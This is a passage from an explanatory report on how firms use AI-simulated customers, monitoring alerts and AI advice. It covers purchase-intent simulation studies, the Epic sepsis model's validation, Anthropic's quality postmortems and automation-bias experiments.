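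When the team asked the model for a number, its answer was nearly always 3, whereas most people had answered 4 or 5. The team therefore asked for a short written reply and worked out the rating from how similar the reply was to each of five reference statements, which ran from very unlikely to buy to very likely. They measured similarity using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

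Suppose the similarities to the five statements are 0.60, 0.62, 0.65, 0.72 and 0.71. Because all sentences about buying things look somewhat alike, the method subtracts the lowest value from each, leaving 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.11. Dividing these by their total of 0.30 gives probabilities of roughly 0%, 7%, 17%, 40% and 37%, for an average rating of about 4.1. The team repeated this with six sets of reference statements and averaged the results.

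With GPT-4o, the synthetic and human average ratings of the 57 products had a correlation of 0.72. By the formula above, the simulation would agree with the survey about three times in four on which of two products people prefer. The study's headline figure is 90% because the researchers divide the simulation's score by the best score they think is achievable, which is their estimate of how well a second survey of different people would agree with the first. That agreement would be imperfect because human surveys are noisy and the products' ratings were all close to 4.0. The researchers estimated it by randomly splitting each survey's respondents in half 2,000 times and correlating the halves.

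This is a reasonable way to score a simulation, but the number is easy to misread. PPC Land's *LLMs achieve 90% accuracy in replicating consumer purchase intent* said that models can replicate "purchase decisions with 90% accuracy". The 90% is how much of the attainable correlation the models reached, not the percentage of answers they got right. The study also didn't involve any actual purchases.

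For nearly all of the 57 products, respondents said on average that they would probably buy. They didn't have to pay for anything, so their answers probably overstate what they would actually buy. Even a perfect simulation of a survey would reproduce such errors. Maier and colleagues also acknowledge that synthetic consumers can't fully reflect budgets or exposure to marketing. *TwinStore* (2026) places simulated shoppers in a virtual shop and checks them against real purchases. However, its evidence on how buyers respond to prices comes from other retailers and pooled studies, and it presents the method only as a way to narrow down options before a test with real customers.

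In some of the Colgate team's experiments, the synthetic ratings matched the distribution of human ratings more closely but ranked the products less accurately. This happened when the team adjusted the instructions to push ratings away from 3, and again when they removed demographic details from the prompts for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the second case, the synthetic ratings had the same average and spread as the human ones, but the ranking fell from about 90% of the attainable correlation to 50% with the best set of reference statements, and to 15.5% when averaged over all six sets. The model gave nearly every product a 4 or a 5, as people do, but barely distinguished between the products. A firm that checked its simulation only by comparing the two distributions would have chosen this version.

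The biggest weakness is that the researchers adjusted the reference statements by hand to fit the same 57 surveys they report results for. They acknowledge this and say nobody knows how well the statements would work elsewhere. They also suspect the method works because people discuss toothpaste and similar products at length online, which gives the model plenty to draw on. The simulated consumers followed real patterns by age and income, but not reliably by gender, region or ethnicity.

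### How both results can be true

The correlations of 0.20 in Peng and colleagues' study and 0.72 in Maier and colleagues' study are compatible because they measure different things. The first measures how well twins reproduce the differences between people's answers to the same question. The second measures how well a simulated panel reproduces the differences between products, using ratings averaged over 150 to 400 people. Errors about individuals partly cancel in an average, so a panel can rank products without describing any of its members correctly.

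This may also explain why demographic details help a panel so much even though they reveal little about any one person. *RealCompanion* (2026) cites a finding by Venkit and colleagues that demographics account for only about 1.5% of the variation in how similarly two people respond. On that figure, the simulated woman in Lyon would resemble her real counterpart little more than a stranger would. Mentioning a tight budget in the prompt may still make the model consider price, which it might otherwise ignore.

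The record is worse on prices themselves. *Using LLMs for Market Research* (Brand, Israeli and Ngwe, 2023, revised 2026) used a language model to estimate what people would pay for products and features. Some estimates came close to those from human studies, but many were inaccurate, and a few had the wrong sign, so that a feature people would pay for appeared to lower the product's value. Training the model further on earlier surveys improved its estimates, including for new features, if the product category and population stayed the same. The researchers found no similar gain for new categories or for differences between customer segments.

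### The right effect with the wrong spread

Firms simulate managers and suppliers as well as shoppers. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave language models nine laboratory experiments from operations management, the study of how firms manage stock, supply chains and queues. Other researchers had recently repeated all nine with human participants and confirmed the results, which makes them a good benchmark. In one, people who must order stock before they know the demand tend to order too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one. In another, sellers at an auction set a higher minimum price when there are more bidders, although the number of bidders doesn't affect the best minimum.

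The models mostly reproduced these effects, often matching both the direction and the statistical significance. They were much worse at reproducing the full range of human answers, missing extreme choices and separate clusters. The study used fairly old models, such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, and left out those designed to reason at length before answering.

Misjudging how much customers vary can reverse a decision even when the average is right. Suppose the most people would pay for a Tarn kettle averages €50. If the standard deviation is €4, raising the price from €40 to €42 loses 1.7% of buyers, and Tarn should switch suppliers. If the standard deviation is €8, the same rise loses 5.9%, and Tarn should stay. Simulated customers usually vary too little, so in a case like this they would make the price rise look safer than it is.

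Zhang and colleagues could narrow the gap by adjusting settings such as how randomly the model picks its words. Telling the model to reason step by step helped in some experiments and hurt in others. A firm would need human data to choose the right settings, but firms buy simulations partly to avoid collecting that data.

### Decisions based on generated demand

A simulation can be useful without matching reality everywhere. If Tarn only wants to find the best price, it needs to know roughly where buyers start dropping out, and errors about people who would pay €90 make no difference.

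*LLM-SAA* (Baek, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated customers by the quality of the decisions they led to. The researchers had a language model generate a distribution of customers' preferences, the prices they would pay, or their demand. They then used a standard optimisation method to find the best decision for that distribution, and calculated how well that decision would have done on real data. They did this for choosing a product range, setting a price and ordering stock. For the product range, the real data were rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 600 people in Japan.

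Their main measure, the competitive ratio, divides the result of the decision based on simulated customers by the result of the best possible decision. A wrong model can lead to a good decision by luck, so they varied the problem, such as by changing the unit cost in the pricing task, and looked for the worst case.

Decisions based on generated data were consistently better than decisions made without any information about customers, and could be about as good as those based on a handful of real observations. Simulating different personas improved the decisions even though the personas did not match individual people. Baek and colleagues also found that the usual statistical measures of distance between distributions can be misleading about which simulation leads to better decisions. The mismatches that Zhang and colleagues found are therefore a reason for caution, but they do not prove that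 decisions based on such simulations will be bad.

This result has two limitations. The sushi rankings have been public for years, so a model may have seen them, or analyses of them, during training. The competitive ratio can also be high when a simulation leads to the wrong choice, if the options are close. For example, if a simulation leads Tarn to switch suppliers and 7% of buyers leave, Tarn earns €930,000 instead of the €950,000 it would have earned by not switching, which is a ratio of 0.98.

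### Customers who repeat the brochure

A simulated panel can also predict customers' average response correctly but be wrong about the reasons for it. The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) gives the example of an electricity supplier that wants households to charge their cars overnight. A synthetic survey might estimate the average willingness to switch correctly but attribute to a cheaper tariff an effect that comes from having a charger at home. The supplier would then cut prices for households that have no charger.

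In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026), who work at a company called Kairosity, looked for errors of this kind in a test of three sunscreens. They had 94 Indian women rate each sunscreen and explain why. They used language models to code each explanation as a set of reasons for or against buying, such as price, trust in the evidence or how the product feels on the skin. They then trained a statistical model to predict the ratings. When the model used only the respondent's background and the product, its predictions were off by an average of 0.86 points on the five-point scale. Adding the women's own reasons reduced the error to 0.63.

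Next they had a language model predict each woman's reasons without seeing what she had written, and fed those predictions into the same statistical model. Across 30 difficult cases, the average error was 1.28 points with the real reasons, 1.76 with no reasons, 1.85 with reasons shuffled between respondents, and 2.28 with the simulated reasons. In these cases, simulated reasons led to larger errors than using another respondent's reasons or none at all.

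The simulations tended to repeat the product's selling points. One woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, but a simulated reason for such a case may list the natural ingredients as an attraction because the advertisement does. Only about one in five of the simulated reasons matched one the woman had given. The study was small and covered one product type, and the researchers chose the cases compared above because they were hard. People's explanations can also be partly justifications after the fact. Still, simulations that repeat selling points can mislead a company. Tarn wrote the description of its new kettle, so if its synthetic respondents praise the reliable thermostat, they may only be repeating that description.

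### Why fluent reasons mislead

Pandey and Jajoo found that the simulated customers' reasons often sounded plausible. A manager would check whether each reason makes sense for that kind of customer, and it usually does, because language models are very good at producing plausible text.

A simulated customer's plausible explanation is evidence that its answer is right only if wrong answers come with plausible explanations less often than right ones do. Suppose a simulated customer is right 60% of the time, and a manager finds 95% of its explanations convincing whether it is right or wrong. After reading a convincing one, she should still put the chance that it is right at 60%. In practice she will probably feel surer, because she is used to people, who often struggle to explain a preference they don't have. Asked what they liked about a product, Colgate's human respondents typically wrote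 brief comments such as "It's good". The synthetic ones gave detailed praise and criticism, which Maier and colleagues count as an advantage of the method. The detail may help with generating ideas, but a brief answer from a real customer can be a sign of indifference, and a model that always gives detailed answers removes that sign.

Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, argue that believable dialogue does not show that a model represents how people decide. They cite a test in which judges talked to a person and a machine and had to say which was the person. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time. The fact that a simulated customer sounds real therefore does not show that it matches real customers.

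Simulated customers can give answers that seem plausible until they are compared with those of real people. Research World's *Synthetic Consumers Are Not Fake Humans* describes interviews in Peru, where a mother on a very low income said she was terrified her children might leave home. Her digital twin called it "a challenge, but I would feel proud". A simulated grandmother of 86 planned to manage her budget with smartphone apps, while her real counterpart, aged 84, did not own a mobile phone.

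### What a rough answer is good for

John Horton of the MIT Sloan School of Management thinks firms should simulate many more of their decisions before making them. In *Generative AI as a tool for market research*, Stackpole reports his argument that market research has always tried to predict the effects of decisions, and that traditional methods are getting worse because response rates have collapsed and results take too long. A company can test three or four versions of a product with real people, but not 700,000. Simulation can narrow the options and reveal problems early. Horton doesn't want anyone to treat its results as final, and he advises trying different models and wordings and keeping records so that others can check the work. He co-founded Expected Parrot, a platform for research with digital personas, and advises Anthropic, so he has an interest in firms adopting simulation.

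Stackpole's example is a pricing experiment that Anthropic ran on its Claude Code tool and partly reversed after developers reacted angrily. She suggests that Anthropic could have simulated the reaction first. Nobody has shown that a simulation would have predicted the anger, and the mega-study gives some reason to doubt it, since its twins were more comfortable with technology than people were.

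The stronger part of the argument is that the alternative to synthetic data is often no data. Stefano Puntoni makes this point in an interview for MRII, saying that companies make most decisions on anecdotes and gut feeling. If Tarn would otherwise rely on one sales director's guess, the equivalent of eight customers could be an improvement. But gut feeling can be informative. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five of their experiments. In all five, the effect on real people fell within the 95% confidence interval of the predictions. The test was small and a confidence interval can be wide, but the result suggests that a firm should ask a few experienced colleagues before assuming it has no information.

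The evidence best supports using simulated customers for screening. A toothpaste maker with 40 ideas and the budget to test five can use a simulated panel to choose the five, since the Colgate results suggest the panel will order a typical pair correctly much more often than chance. Testing with real customers will expose bad ideas that the panel let through but not good ideas that it rejected, so the firm should include one or two rejected ideas, chosen at random, to see how often the panel rejects good ones. High scorers also tend to disappoint, as a later section explains. Simulated objections are similarly useful for suggesting what to ask real customers about. Taillandier and colleagues consider such exploratory work defensible if the pattern persists after rewording the prompts and changing the model.

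The case that AI-simulated customers match real ones is much weaker for products unlike anything people have discussed online, for comparisons between groups of customers, and for predictions of what one person will do. Crowley Webb used personas to price a business that had not yet opened, which is the kind of use where Brand and colleagues found many of the errors. According to Taillandier and colleagues, current methods do not support precise numerical forecasts from language models alone.

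Tarn's 3% is a forecast of that kind. A survey of 400 real customers would have a standard error of about one percentage point, small enough to tell 3% from 7%, but it would still measure what people say they would do. Firms can also combine twins with a real sample, as a later section explains. Tarn would learn more by selling the kettle at €42 in a few shops for a month. It could first use the simulation to choose which of a dozen explanations for the price rise to try there.

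## What monitoring signals miss

Tarn's plan also depends on a monitoring system's estimate that Brill has a 20% chance of failing. A firm runs a simulation when it has a decision to make, but its monitoring runs all the time and raises no alert on most days. Managers therefore have to judge how much weight to give both an alert and the absence of one.

### What an alert is worth

Three quantities determine how much an alert should worry Tarn. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that have a problem. *Sensitivity* is the share of real problems that trigger an alert, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of problem-free cases that trigger one.

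Suppose Tarn monitors 200 suppliers for 50 weeks, and 10 of the 10,000 supplier-weeks contain a real problem. The detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No problem | 200 | 9,790 | 9,990 |
| Total | 209 | 9,791 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 209 alerts, or 4.3%, are real. The 90% is the share of the 10 bad weeks that the detector catches, not the chance that an alert is right. Good weeks outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1, so false alerts from 2% of the good weeks far outnumber real alerts from 90% of the bad ones. Catching all ten problems would therefore raise the share of alerts that are real only to 4.8%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.2% would raise it to 31%.

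An alert that is wrong 96% of the time can still be worth checking. If a check costs €50 and catching a problem early saves €10,000, Tarn would spend about €10,000 a year on checks and save €90,000. Tarn's purchasing manager would make only about four checks a week, but would have to keep making them even after dozens in a row had found nothing.

### Why people stop reading alerts

Computer security has this problem on a much larger scale. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that overloaded analysts suppress whole categories of alert or skim the list by the severity score that the software assigns,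 which leaves gaps that skilled attackers can exploit.

People often call this *alert fatigue*, a term that covers two explanations. Staff may have too many alerts to sort through, or they may grow used to an alert and stop reacting to it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested both in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year, about things like vaccines and cancer screening, and accepted about a fifth of them. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each extra reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

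The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Responses to new reminders also did not decline over time, which is evidence against clinicians simply getting used to them, though only six new reminders were suitable for that test. The study compared clinicians without assigning them different numbers of alerts, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. It still suggests that a firm should remove repeated and uninformative alerts before trying to make old ones look new.

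Dismissing an alert is often correct. The review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study of two large medical centres where doctors overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. Those percentages alone do not show harm. A manager who dismissed every alert from Tarn's detector would be right 96% of the time but would miss all nine problems.

Telling software not to raise an alert may have a longer effect than ignoring one, because the instruction stays in place until someone removes it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced such exclusions through the history of a large public collection of security rules. In one case, routine upgrades of an antivirus program kept triggering a rule, so a maintainer stopped the rule from reacting to the type of account involved. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and the researchers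 estimate that 86.7% remain in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one covering a type of attack. Maintainers add exclusions when there are too many unwanted alerts, but nobody is responsible for removing them later. Individual firms may clean up their own rules more often than the volunteers and staff who maintain a public collection.

### What silence is worth

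Silence is easiest to interpret using odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. When a detector stays silent,

odds of a problem afterwards = odds before × (1 − sensitivity)/(1 − false-positive rate)

For Tarn's detector, the multiplier is 0.10/0.98, or about 0.10. The odds of a problem in any week are 1 to 999 before checking the screen and 1 to 9,790 after a silent week, which matches the "no alert" column of the table. Silence from this detector is good evidence against the kinds of problem it can detect.

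Monitoring gives no warning, however, if the metal plant that Brill shares with its possible replacement is about to close but Brill's deliveries, bills and news coverage haven't changed yet. The weekly chance of an alert is then 2% with or without the problem, so a week without an alert multiplies the odds of a closure by 0.98/0.98, which is 1. The odds stay the same after any number of weeks without an alert, although the screen looks just as reassuring.

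In practice, an organisation usually faces a mixture of risks, some harder to detect than others. If five of Tarn's ten problems start at the metal plant, the detector will miss 5.4 of the ten on average instead of one, and silence will multiply the odds of a problem by 0.55. Tarn would believe that a quiet week had cut the risk by 90%, when the actual reduction was 45%.

Tarn can't easily discover this from its records. It calculated the 90% from past problems that someone had noticed and recorded, so the figure also leaves out any kind of problem that nobody recorded. Planting known faults to test the monitor, which a later section covers, helps only with faults that someone has thought of.

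### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals provide some of the best measurements of how often monitoring systems raise alerts and how often they miss real cases. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes health-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%).

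About 12% of the sepsis alerts were correct, and the absence of an alert was even less informative. The figures imply a sensitivity of 33% and a false-positive rate of 17%, so the absence of an alert multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 0.81. A patient with no alert had a 5.4% chance of sepsis, compared with 6.6% for patients in general.

Epic's own tests of its sepsis model had given better results. A common measure of such models is the chance that they score a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it. Guessing would achieve 50%, Epic reported 76% to 83%, and the Michigan team found 63%. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined a case. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan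 team discarded scores from after the intervention, because a warning is of little use by then. Only 183 of the patients the model flagged had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of sepsis that matters less to hospitals and patients.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. The new version ranked patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time and did better than the first version at every site. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of alerts were right. But that threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one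 site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected.

The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score that early. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the model's sensitivity there from 60% to 42%.

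Results also depend on what counts as one prediction. A preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that the second version ranked patients correctly 86% of the time when each hospital stay counted once, but only 62% when every score counted separately. Counted by score, about 4% of alerts were right, almost the same as in Tarn's example. Nurses see alerts one at a time, so the per-score results are closer to their experience. Epic says 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

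### When a signal drifts

*Drift* is a change in the world or the data that alters what a signal means. Hospitals saw a sudden example when COVID-19 arrived. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts from Epic's original sepsis model rose by 43%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

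The alerts may still have been accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and the study didn't measure how many of them had sepsis. A rise in alerts can result from sicker patients or from a less accurate model.

Drift is harder to notice when it makes a detector raise fewer alerts. Suppose Tarn's suppliers all start using a finance service that pays their bills on time, even when they are short of cash. The detector can no longer use unpaid bills as a warning sign, and its sensitivity falls from 90% to 45%. Over the year it raises 204 alerts instead of 209. Nearly all the alerts were already false, so losing half of the true alerts barely changes the total. For the same reason, if real problems rise fivefold, from 10 to 50, while sensitivity stays at 90%, alerts increase by only 17%, from 209 to 244.

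Tarn could learn almost nothing about its suppliers or its detector from the number of alerts, which many dashboards show. It would have to compare the alerts with what later happened. Within a year, Tarn would probably notice a fall from nine problems caught to four or five, but only if someone keeps a list of the problems the detector missed.

### Averages and failing parts

An average can hide a failure in one part of a system. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in one network. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions. An overall score would have overstated how well it worked in the hospitals with the most sepsis.

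A fault that affects a small part of a large system may hardly change the average. Suppose an AI service answers 95% of test questions correctly, and a fault cuts this to 50% for 0.8% of requests. The overall score falls to 94.6%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 0.7 points, so nobody would notice the drop. To have a good chance of detecting it, engineers would need to test the service on roughly 60,000 questions before the fault and another 60,000 after it.

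### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

The 0.8% comes from a real case described in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The company's Claude language models gave some users worse answers that August and September. Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not tell them apart from the usual variation in feedback and did not investigate until late August. It found three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

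| Fault | Began | Fixed | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September | Worse answers, repeatedly for some people |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
| Bug in selecting the next word | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | A prompt that worked once and failed the next time |

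The first fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Complaints jumped on the 29th, but engineers did not immediately connect them with such an ordinary change. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had problems for a whole conversation while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The fix took until 16 September to reach all of Anthropic's own platform and until 18 September to reach Amazon's.

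Anthropic had seen signs of the third fault in December 2024, when its software occasionally discarded the most probable next word, and had added a workaround. In August it fixed what it believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, including whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

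Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so an answer can pass a test despite an error along the way. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that its privacy rules kept engineers from reading problem conversations that users had not reported. It has since written more sensitive evaluations, added a test for unexpected characters and replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation. It also promised better tools for investigating complaints and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live service. Testing the live service matters most for the first fault, because even 60,000 questions would not reveal it if none passed through the faulty routing.

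### Anthropic's three changes of 2026

In March 2026 users began complaining about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three product changes. The company started investigating in early March, but at first neither its staff's use of the tool nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

| Change | Began | Fixed or reversed | Effect on users |
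|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool, and probably usage limits that ran out sooner |
| Instruction to write shorter replies | 16 April | 20 April | Poorer code |

Internal tests had shown that the first change would slightly lower intelligence and make waits much shorter, and Anthropic deliberately accepted that trade. It misjudged whether its users would prefer higher intelligence or shorter waits, and more accurate tests would not have prevented that mistake.

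The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software deleted it at every later step, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and use by staff. Two unrelated experiments inside the company also made the bug hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week. A test that never leaves a session idle for more than an hour will pass whether or not this bug is present, so a pass has a multiplier of 1 and leaves the odds of the bug unchanged.

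Several weeks of internal testing showed no sign of harm from the third change. During the investigation, engineers removed the model's standing instructions line by line and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the instruction.

Each change affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact version customers get. It also promised to run broad evaluations on each model whenever it changes the standing instructions, and to gradually introduce any change that might reduce quality, after a longer trial period. In a retrospective test, its newest model found the deletion bug when given enough of the surrounding code, and the previous model did not. The engineers already knew which changes to give it, which made the task easier than finding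 a bug in advance.

Each postmortem is a company's account of its own failures, but some outside evidence supports the second. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files. She found that the tool had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ says these symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic gave, although the postmortem does not confirm all of her claims.

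In both years, users noticed the problems before the company's tests detected them. A firm can't simply rely on complaints instead, because a product with millions of users gets them every day and most don't point to a new fault. This base-rate problem partly explains the delays. Complaints also depend on someone watching the output. One user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a person working with the tool can see the quality drop and correct it, while in an automated process the errors may surface only several tasks later. User ratings can also improve while a product gets worse, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which a later section covers.

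### Commonwealth Bank's phone calls

Managers can also use a signal about one part of a business to make a decision about the whole. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, told its staff union that it would cut 90 jobs. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that the bank planned to replace 45 of them with an AI voice bot on its customer enquiry line. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*.

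The union called this "an outright lie". It said calls were rising, and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones (Finance Sector Union, *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*). The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the 45 cuts and apologised. The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*). According to the union, managers admitted they had not properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months.

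The two sides' public statements don't include weekly call totals, so they don't show who was right, and both claims could be true. Suppose staff were answering 50,000 calls a week, the bot took over 2,000 of those, and customers then made 5,000 more calls to staff. Staff would now answer 53,000 calls, 6% more than before, but a dashboard for the bot would correctly show 2,000 calls saved compared with having no bot. The bank needed to know the staff's workload to decide how many people to employ, and the overtime was a sign of that workload that didn't depend on the bot's figures.

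### What is hard to compute

*Adding fuel to the misinformed flames* (Othman and Spence, 2026), an essay published by King's College London, describes a company that uses an AI platform to assess climate risk across its suppliers. Its managers feel that they are responding to the environment, but they are working with emissions estimates, supplier categories and risk scores. The company may gradually lose sight of whatever is hard to quantify, such as the long-term resilience of ecosystems, irreversible damage and obligations to future generations.

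In their essay, Othman and Spence build on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of *bounded rationality*, that people simplify a complicated world because they can't take all of it in. They argue that with AI, much of the simplifying happens before a manager starts to think. They present no data showing that managers pay less attention to unscored problems after adopting such a platform, and plenty of firms ignored ecosystems without any software. For a company that had measured nothing before, a rough emissions estimate may be an improvement.

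The argument is strongest where the software combines its numbers into a single score. Suppose Tarn's platform rates Brill on carbon emissions, late deliveries and unpaid bills, but has no data on the river that Brill's factory discharges into. Leaving the river out affects the ranking exactly as giving it a weight of zero would. A manager who uses the ranking therefore accepts that weight, even if she would never agree that the river is worth nothing.

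Othman and Spence recommend that firms be more open about the assumptions and weights in their systems, and discuss the scores with experts and with colleagues from other departments. Discussing the scores is probably more useful for finding omissions. A list of weights would show Tarn's purchasing manager how much late deliveries count towards Brill's score, but she would have to know about the river already to notice it was missing.

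## Why managers defer to AI output

A wrong risk score or a missing alert harms Tarn only if someone relies on the system. Automation bias can lead the purchasing manager to make two kinds of error. If a data error raises a sound supplier's risk score and she drops the supplier, she makes an *error of commission*, which means following wrong output. If the metal plant is about to close and she doesn't ask about it because her screen shows no alert, she makes an *error of omission*, which means missing a problem the system did not flag.

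The harm from omission depends on what she stops doing. Suppose her phone calls to suppliers used to uncover six in every ten problems. When half of all problems start at the metal plant, Tarn's detector catches 4.6 in ten. If she keeps phoning, and her calls work equally well on the problems the detector misses, about 2.2 in ten will go undetected. If she stops phoning because she relies on the detector, 5.4 in ten will go undetected, more than the four in ten that were missed before Tarn bought it.

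The experiments below mostly measure errors of commission, because researchers can easily plant a wrong answer and count who accepts it.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Each participant answered seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

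Some participants could consult a version of ChatGPT built into the survey, as often as they liked. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. The first experiment involved 359 people in a laboratory.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
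| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy therefore rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by about 15 when it was wrong.

The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones that people tend to give anyway. More than half of the answers from people without a chatbot were also wrong. The fall in accuracy is a better measure, but it includes puzzles that participants answered without opening the chatbot. If the chatbot affected only those who consulted it, its wrong answers cut their accuracy by about 27 percentage points (14.3/0.528). This means that roughly one in four of these consultations led someone who would have answered correctly to answer wrongly.

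Participants also had good reason to trust the chatbot. Nobody had told them it would be wrong half the time, and most had probably found ChatGPT more reliable than that.

People with access to the chatbot were on average 77% confident in their answers, compared with 65% for those without it. Those who happened to see more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, which measured confidence on each puzzle, confidence did not differ significantly between puzzles the chatbot got right and those it got wrong. A manager who decides what to double-check by how sure she feels would therefore have had little warning of the chatbot's mistakes.

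Shaw and Nave call this behaviour *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They contrast it with using a calculator, where the person hands over one task but stays in charge of the reasoning. Across the three experiments, they classify as surrender 73% of the cases in which someone consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer. However, they classify cases by the answer people gave, so someone who studied the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing is counted the same way as someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that people follow wrong advice, but weaker evidence that they do so with little scrutiny.

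Money and immediate feedback helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones. In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% for other participants. They also accepted slightly more of the right answers (92% compared with 88%), so they had not just become more suspicious of everything.

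Even with payment and feedback, participants accepted more than half of the wrong answers. They learned their results within seconds, which few firms can match. Tarn, for example, may wait a year to find out whether Brill fails. The experiment also tested payment and feedback only together, so it can't show how much payment would achieve alone.

### What the average hides

If an AI answers a share *p* of questions correctly, these results imply that access to it changes average accuracy by

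25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 15 percentage points

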